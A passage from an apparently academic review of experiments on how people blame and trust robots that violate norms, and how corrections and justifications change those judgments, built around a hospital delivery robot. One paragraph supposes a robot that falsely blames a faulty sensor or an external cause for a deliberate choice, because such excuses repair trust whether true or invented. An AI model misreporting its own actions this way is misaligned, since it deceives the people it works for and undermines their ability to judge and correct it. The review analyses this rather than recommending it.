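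The same could happen in the hospital. The robot tells the nurse that the lift is out of order and updates only that belief in its model of her. But she might also suspect that a power cut has affected the corridor lock, or conclude that the robot is good at keeping track of repairs, or instead that robots are unreliable around lifts. The robot's next explanation would then start from a model that doesn't match hers.

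Vasileiou and Yeoh argue that model reconciliation should allow for these larger revisions. Their procedure adds the explanation to a person's beliefs, then removes a set of beliefs to restore consistency while keeping the fact that the explanation was meant to explain. Many sets can meet this condition, and the procedure doesn't predict which one a particular person will choose. A robot could use it to list the models the observer might end up with, but would still need evidence about which are likely.

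An explanation can still work if the nurse makes extra revisions to her beliefs. A stable explanation is guaranteed to keep working if she infers further true facts, such as that the robot must have a badge, but not if she invents a false one, such as a second lift that opens when the first is broken.

It is unclear how often nurses would revise their beliefs so much. In the experiments, participants received information that contradicted a conclusion and had to work out which of the statements behind it was wrong. Nurses told "The lift is out of order" would have less to work out, because this directly replaces one belief with another.

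The experiments more closely resemble a case where the robot gives a vague answer. If it says only that it had no way to avoid the ward, it contradicts the nurse's conclusion and leaves her to work out which of her assumptions was wrong. Participants in that situation usually changed a general rule. The nurse might likewise decide that robots can't use lifts, when in fact this lift is broken today. She might then carry the medicine upstairs herself tomorrow. Telling her that the lift is broken makes this mistake less likely, and asking her afterwards which routes she thinks the robot can use would reveal it.

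## Experiments on how people judge a robot's violation and its account

Even if the explanation convinces the nurse that the robot had no violation-free plan, she may still blame it for disturbing the patients and may not trust it with the next delivery. Psychologists have studied what increases or reduces the blame people place on one another. Fewer experiments involve robots, and most of those measure trust, not blame.

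### What blame depends on

Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2014), in *A Theory of Blame*, describe blame as the result of a series of judgments, which they call the Path Model:

1. Did an event violate a norm?
2. Did an agent cause it?
3. Did the agent bring it about intentionally?
4. If so, did the agent's reasons justify it? Good reasons lead to little blame and bad ones to a lot.
5. If not, should the agent have prevented it, and could it have?

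In the model, people consider whether the agent could have prevented an event only if the event was unintentional. The hospital robot crossed the ward on purpose, so the nurse would consider its reasons instead. Avoidability still matters, because being on time is a good reason to cross the ward only if no harmless route would also have been on time. As long as the nurse thinks the lift works, she can understand that the robot was hurrying to meet a deadline and still find its route unjustified.

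The questions about unintentional events fit the robot that hasn't heard about the lift's repair, because it meant to cross the ward but not to commit an avoidable violation. The nurse would ask whether it should have checked the lift and whether it had time to. If the Path Model applies to robots, people should blame a robot more for skipping the check when it had fifty minutes to spare than when it had only ten.

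Malle and colleagues add that blaming someone in public requires grounds. People can say "It's just wrong, I can't tell you why", but they can't acceptably say the same about who deserves blame. The nurse blames the robot because she believes it could have taken the lift. Correcting that belief removes her grounds for blame but doesn't change her view that waking patients is wrong. The correction should therefore reduce her blame more than her judgment of wrongness, and experimenters who ask only "How wrong was this?" could miss the effect.

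Outcomes affect blame too. Kupfer et al. (2026), in *Mental states*, review experiments in which people judged wrongness mainly by what the agent wanted and believed, but blamed the same reckless act more when it caused severe harm, partly because people infer more carelessness from worse harm. If a startled patient fell out of bed as the robot passed, the nurse might think the robot had been careless even if she knew the other routes were closed.

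Other work gives some reason to expect corrections to help. Kim, Theriault and colleagues (2022) studied how people update moral judgments after learning something that reframes what happened. They report a "positivity bias", which they explain partly by how far the new information leads people to attribute behaviour to external causes. A broken lift is an external cause, but they studied how people form impressions of other people, not robots.

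People may not judge robots by the same standards as humans. *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice* (Kox, Hennekens and colleagues, 2025) describes trolley-problem research in which people blamed a human for pulling the lever but blamed a robot for not pulling it. It also cites experiments by Hidalgo and colleagues, who concluded that people generally judge humans by their intentions and machines by their results. If that is right, "I couldn't have known" will excuse a robot less than a human porter. But Kox and colleagues found no difference between a human partner and a robot in their own experiment. With only 22 people in each group, they could easily have missed a modest difference.

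### Justifications and mere explanations

A justification names the norms or values an action served, while a mere explanation gives the reason it happened. "I crossed the ward because it was the route to the patient" is an explanation. "I crossed the ward because getting medicine to a patient on time matters more than an undisturbed rest hour" is a justification.

*The Power of Justifications to Repair Human-Robot Trust, Even Under Moral Disagreement* reports three experiments, with 3,596 participants in total, about robots that have to violate one norm to keep another. Justifications reduced moral disapproval and restored the robot's perceived trustworthiness more than mere explanations did, even when participants disagreed with what the robot had done. The paper concludes that people can blame a robot for a particular violation and still appreciate its general competence to make trustworthy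 decisions.

Malle and Phillips (2023) found a similar result with robots in moral dilemmas, where acting and not acting might both violate norms. Justifications based on normative principles preserved trust and reduced blame, but causal explanations didn't, even though they were correct.

The moral disagreement in these experiments was about which norm should come first, whereas the nurse shares the robot's ranking and thinks it could have kept both norms. The results therefore may not count against model reconciliation, even though "The lift is out of order" is a correct causal statement that names no value and so seems to belong with the less effective kind of account.

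A justification on its own should therefore do little to persuade her. "Punctual medicine matters more" justifies the violation only if the robot had to choose, and she believes it didn't. She needs the correction to see that there was a conflict. Once she sees it, she can supply the justification herself, because she ranks the two norms as the robot does.

A nurse who puts rest first needs both the correction and the justification. Only the justification addresses her view that the robot should have waited, and the experiments suggest that it would help even if she still disagreed. On this reading, the results show that a robot should add a justification when it can't be sure how an observer ranks the norms, but they are not evidence against corrections.

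That argument assumes people reason carefully about what a justification presupposes, and they may not. Someone who hears that the robot cares about resting patients might infer that it had no alternative, and stop wondering about the lift. A justification alone would then lead her to blame the robot less while leaving her wrong about the facts.

### Which reason people want to hear

In *Stealing Is Wrong... and Too Hard to Pull Off Successfully*, Hanson, Briggs and colleagues (2025) studied what a robot should say when asked to do something both wrong and beyond its abilities. They compared the two kinds of reason directly, but for requests a robot refuses rather than violations it has committed.

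In the videos, a small humanoid robot, Nao, stands between two people, one of them asleep. The other person tells it to push, drop or throw a cup onto the sleeper. The researchers varied how hard the request was by changing the action, and how wrong it was by changing what the cup contained (nothing, water or hot coffee). The robot always refused, giving no reason, a reason based on norms (such as that this would harm the sleeper), a reason based on capacity (such as a 50% chance of missing), or both kinds of reason.

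Each of the 97 participants saw three of the nine requests, watched all four refusals for each, and picked the one they preferred.

| Reason given | Times chosen | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Norm only | 132 | 45% |
| Norm and capacity | 126 | 43% |
| None | 20 | 7% |
| Capacity only | 13 | 4% |

People wanted to hear about the norm almost 90% of the time, and were about evenly split on whether to hear about capacity as well. Their choices hardly varied with how wrong or how difficult the request was. The researchers calculated that the choices were more than 7,000 times as likely if these factors had no effect as if they had one, but they seem to have counted each person's three choices as independent.

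Some participants who wanted the robot to cite only the norm thought its capacity was irrelevant, since its ability to aim shouldn't determine whether it throws things at people. Others wanted it to give both reasons because they thought users should know what the robot can do, for example before asking it to throw something away. A few hoped that mentioning capacity would discourage people from asking again.

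Hanson and colleagues point out that each reason can mislead when the robot gives it alone. A robot that mentions only its poor aim seems to imply that it would throw the coffee if it could. If it mentions only the norm, people may think it can throw accurately. Similarly, if the hospital robot says only that the lift and the corridor were closed, the nurse might think it is indifferent to the patients' rest.

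The comparison is limited because a robot needs only one reason to refuse a request, either a norm or a lack of capacity. A robot that shouldn't throw coffee doesn't need to discuss whether it can throw accurately. The hospital robot may need to show both that the harmless routes were closed and that crossing was better than being late to defend its violation. The preference for explanations that cite norms over those that cite capacity might shrink or disappear in that case.

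Hanson and colleagues acknowledge a more basic problem. Before the videos, they told participants that pushing would be somewhat challenging for the robot and throwing nearly impossible. The capacity reasons therefore repeated what participants already knew, and might not have worked as "model reconciliation devices". People who had believed that Nao could throw well might have valued those reasons more. Participants also thought all the requests were wrong. Even those involving an empty cup scored 4.7 on average on a scale from 1 to 7, so the study can't show what people want to hear when a norm is minor or in dispute.

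The even split is some evidence against the idea that the shortest sufficient explanation is always best, since nearly half the choices were for the longest refusal offered. However, participants watched the videos at their leisure, and Hanson and colleagues note that people under time pressure may prefer something shorter.

### Understanding the rules a robot follows

Kasenberg and colleagues evaluated their shopping robot, which answers "why" questions by comparing norm violations. They recruited 90 people online and had usable data from 89. Each person read five short transcripts of a human questioning the robot, which came in three versions:

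- In the full version, the robot gave the system's actual answers in ordinary English, and the user could ask what rules an alternative would have broken.
- The second version had the same content in much cruder wording, with pieces of the robot's logic pasted into stock sentences.
- In the third version, the researchers wrote the robot's lines by hand and kept them vague. The robot replied that the alternative "would have broken more important rules", but it didn't identify them.

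After each transcript, participants rated on a five-point scale whether they understood what the robot was trying to communicate, whether they understood how it makes decisions, and whether they trusted its ability "to obey norms in a principled way".

| Rating | Effect of version | Share of variation explained | Full version against crude wording | Full version against vague content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
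| Understood the message | F(2, 86) = 14.26, p < .001 | 25% | Higher, p < .001 | Higher, p < .001 |
| Understood its decisions | F(2, 86) = 16.82, p < .001 | 28% | Higher, p < .001 | Higher, p = .001 |
| Trusted it to obey norms | F(2, 86) = 5.70, p = .005 | 12% | Higher, p = .004 | Not significant, p = .060 |

The comparison with the crudely worded version tests only the wording, since both versions had the same content. People trusted the robot more when it didn't recite formulas, which is a reason to word explanations well but is little evidence of which facts or norms to include. The comparison with the vague version is more relevant to content. Naming the rules improved understanding, but its effect on trust fell just short of significance. The paper nonetheless concludes that both comparisons confirmed its hypothesis about trust.

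The study provides even less evidence about complaints that a violation was avoidable. Even the full version doesn't explain why the robot couldn't buy everything. Participants also had no reason to think the robot could afford both items, so the robot had no false belief to correct. Nobody asked them whether they blamed the robot.

*Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations* (2022) tested whether people can work out a robot's moral principle from one example. Participants read the trolley problem, a robot's verdict on it and a one-sentence explanation of the verdict. The explanation followed one of three principles: deontology, utilitarianism or do-no-harm. Half of the versions were contrastive, meaning they also gave a verdict on the other option, which was to leave the lever alone.

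Participants then read a second dilemma, in which the only way to stop the trolley is to push a man off a bridge. They rated how likely the robot was to reach various verdicts, regardless of their own views. The researchers recruited 300 people and report analysing data from 245, although the group sizes they give add up to 242.

People's predictions depended strongly on the principle they had read about (F(6, 944) = 33.45, p < .0001). Those who had read the utilitarian explanation thought the robot was more likely to approve of pushing the man than readers of the other two explanations did. They must have used the robot's reason and not just its first verdict, because both the utilitarian and the deontological robot had said that pulling the lever was permissible.

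Contrastive explanations did not do statistically significantly better than the others. One possible reason the researchers give is that people draw the contrast for themselves. This is plausible for the trolley problem, where everybody knows there are exactly two options, but it would be risky to assume in the hospital. If the robot says only that crossing the ward was permissible because it led to the best outcome, the nurse will compare crossing the ward with taking the lift, which the robot knew was closed.

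An observer can also predict a robot's decisions without accepting them. A nurse could learn from one explanation that a robot always puts deadlines first, predict its routes perfectly, and still ask the hospital to remove it.

### Trust after a refusal or a trade-off

Two recent experiments used games to track people's trust in a robot over time. In *When Robots Say No* (2025), Webb, Huang and colleagues had 38 people search a burning building with a robot teammate. Halfway through the game, the player needed the robot's help with a fire, but it didn't come because it was helping someone else leave the building, which the player couldn't see. The robot told half of the players only "I'm busy." It told the others that it couldn't come right then because it had to help someone evacuate first. In both groups, it returned after 30 seconds and the game continued.

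The game regularly asked players how much they trusted the robot, from 1 to 10.

| | Before the refusal | Just after | End of the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm busy" | 8.1 | 4.3 | 6.2 |
| Reason given | 8.0 | 4.7 | 7.9 |

The explanation hardly reduced the initial drop in trust, but by the end those players trusted the robot almost as much as before, and significantly more than the other group did (p = .026). If trust had been measured only right after the explanation, explaining would have seemed not to help.

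A longer questionnaire, given before and after the game, showed a weaker result. Average trust fell about as much with the explanation (5.8 points) as without it (6.4 points). Webb and colleagues emphasize that only the fall without the explanation was statistically significant, but that doesn't show that the two falls differ.

Of these experiments, the firefighting game comes closest to model reconciliation, because the robot tells the player something true that she couldn't have known. But unlike "The lift is out of order", which contains only a fact, the robot's statement also makes an obvious moral point, since few people would put a fire ahead of a person who needs to get out. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of the fact from the effect of the moral point.

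Kox and colleagues studied what happens when a robot reveals that it made a trade-off. They had 44 students carry out two simulated military missions behind a guide, either a robot or a human, that was supposed to steer them around explosives. On each mission, an explosion went off a few metres ahead without hurting anyone. On one mission, the guide later blamed an error, saying that its sensor had been too weak to detect the explosive. On the other, it described a choice, saying that it had recommended the quickest route because they were losing time, and that it knew this had exposed the student to danger.

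The students rated the guide from 1 to 5 on ability, benevolence (whether it acted in their interest) and integrity.

| Explanation | Rating | Before the explosion | After the explosion | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error | Ability | 4.0 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| | Benevolence | 3.8 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| | Integrity | 3.9 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| Choice | Ability | 4.2 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| | Benevolence | 4.0 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
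| | Integrity | 4.1 | 3.1 | 3.2 |

The robot's perceived benevolence and integrity returned almost to their initial levels after the error explanation. After the choice explanation, perceived integrity hardly changed and perceived benevolence fell further. Every group received an explanation, so some of the recovery may have come with time, but time can't explain why the two explanations had different results.

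This seems to conflict with the experiments on justifications, because the guide does name a value in the choice explanation, the need to keep moving. One possible reason for the difference is that the guide had put the student herself in danger, and people may be slower to forgive a trade-off that puts them at risk. Another is that the explanation implies there was a slower, safer route, so the student has no reason to think the danger was unavoidable. It resembles a hospital robot's explanation that "I crossed the ward because it was quicker." If the guide had added that every other route was also mined, perceived benevolence might have recovered, but Kox and colleagues didn't test this.

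The error explanation is closer to the claim that the robot knew of no violation-free plan. Its success suggests that people are fairly willing to excuse a robot's ignorance, at least once. The wording also included an admission of failure, which Kox and colleagues think may have made it work as an apology. In answers to open questions, some students blamed the sensor rather than the guide, even when the guide was a robot with the sensor built in.

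A designer who cared only about trust ratings might therefore have the hospital robot blame a faulty sensor for a route that it chose deliberately. Webb and colleagues mention a similar result from Bai and Chen, who had a robot depart from a person's directions and then give different explanations. Trust recovered most when the robot blamed external factors and least when it attributed the failure to its own integrity. A broken lift is an external factor, so blaming one would help repair trust whether the explanation was true or invented.

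Saying "I had no way to avoid it" could also backfire if it sounds like a denial. In Mélot-Chesnel and De Graaf's laboratory study, *Would You Trust Me Now?*, a robot's denial caused people more discomfort than an apology or an offer to make amends, whether the violation concerned its competence or its integrity. The hospital robot denies only that it had a harmless alternative, not that it disturbed the patients. Listeners may be more likely to notice the difference if the robot admits the violation first.

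A robot can sometimes involve people before it violates a norm. Welzel, Wohlrab and Obaid (2025), in *Trustworthy Conflict Resolution in Human-Robot Interactions*, recommend that robots balance automation with user involvement when requirements conflict. At the ward door, the robot could tell the nurse that both other routes are closed and ask whether it should cross or wait. She would then share the decision and have little reason to object later that she had not been told about the lift.

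### A direct test of corrections and blame

Neither these experiments nor the planning studies with maps and rovers led people to believe falsely that a violation-free plan existed, then corrected that belief and measured the change in blame. The hospital example would be a reasonable way to test this.

Participants would first watch a video of the morning, in which someone rides the lift and someone else walks through the back corridor. This gives them their own evidence that both routes are open. They then see the robot cross the ward during the rest hour, and rate how much they blame it, how wrong its action was and how far they trust it. They also say which routes they think the robot could have used. Next, they hear one of four accounts, chosen at random:

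| | Without a justification | With a justification |
|---|---|---|
| Without a correction | "I crossed the ward to deliver medicine." | "I crossed the ward because medicine on time matters more than a quiet rest hour." |
| With a correction | "I crossed the ward to deliver medicine. The lift was out of order and the corridor was locked." | The correction and the justification together |

The accounts without a correction would need some true but irrelevant detail, such as the patient's room number, so that a robot that gives a correction doesn't seem more forthcoming merely because it says more. Participants would repeat all their ratings right after the account and again after watching a few uneventful deliveries, since an explanation's benefit may take time to appear.

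If people blame the robot because they think it could have avoided the violation, the correction should reduce blame with or without the justification, especially among people who stop believing that a harmless route existed. If they care mainly about the robot's values, the justification should reduce blame even among those who still think the lift was running. The justification might also have little effect until people accept that the norms conflicted, in which case it would reduce blame more after the correction.

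Two more groups would help to interpret the results. One would see the out-of-order sign and the locked door from the start, and so would never hold the false belief. This group would show how much people still blame the robot when they know all along that it had no harmless option. If corrected participants blame the robot more than this group does, either their first impression still affects their judgment or they don't quite believe the robot. The other group would hear only that the lift was out of order, and so would still think the robot could have used the corridor. If their blame falls as far as that of people who hear about both routes, participants are responding to any excuse without checking whether it is sufficient.

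Such an experiment would need many more participants than most of those above. By the usual standards (a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect), detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations between two groups takes about 175 people in each. Detecting that a justification's effect is 0.3 standard deviations larger after a correction takes about 350 people in each of the four main groups, or 1,400 in all.

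The same materials could test how people judge the robot when it is wrong. In this version, participants would learn after the robot's account that a technician had repaired the lift at noon. The researchers could vary whether the robot had ten or fifty minutes left when it decided not to check. If blame rises with the time available, people are judging the robot by what it could have found out, as the Path Model predicts they would judge a person who didn't know. If blame is the same in both cases, they may be judging the robot by the result alone.
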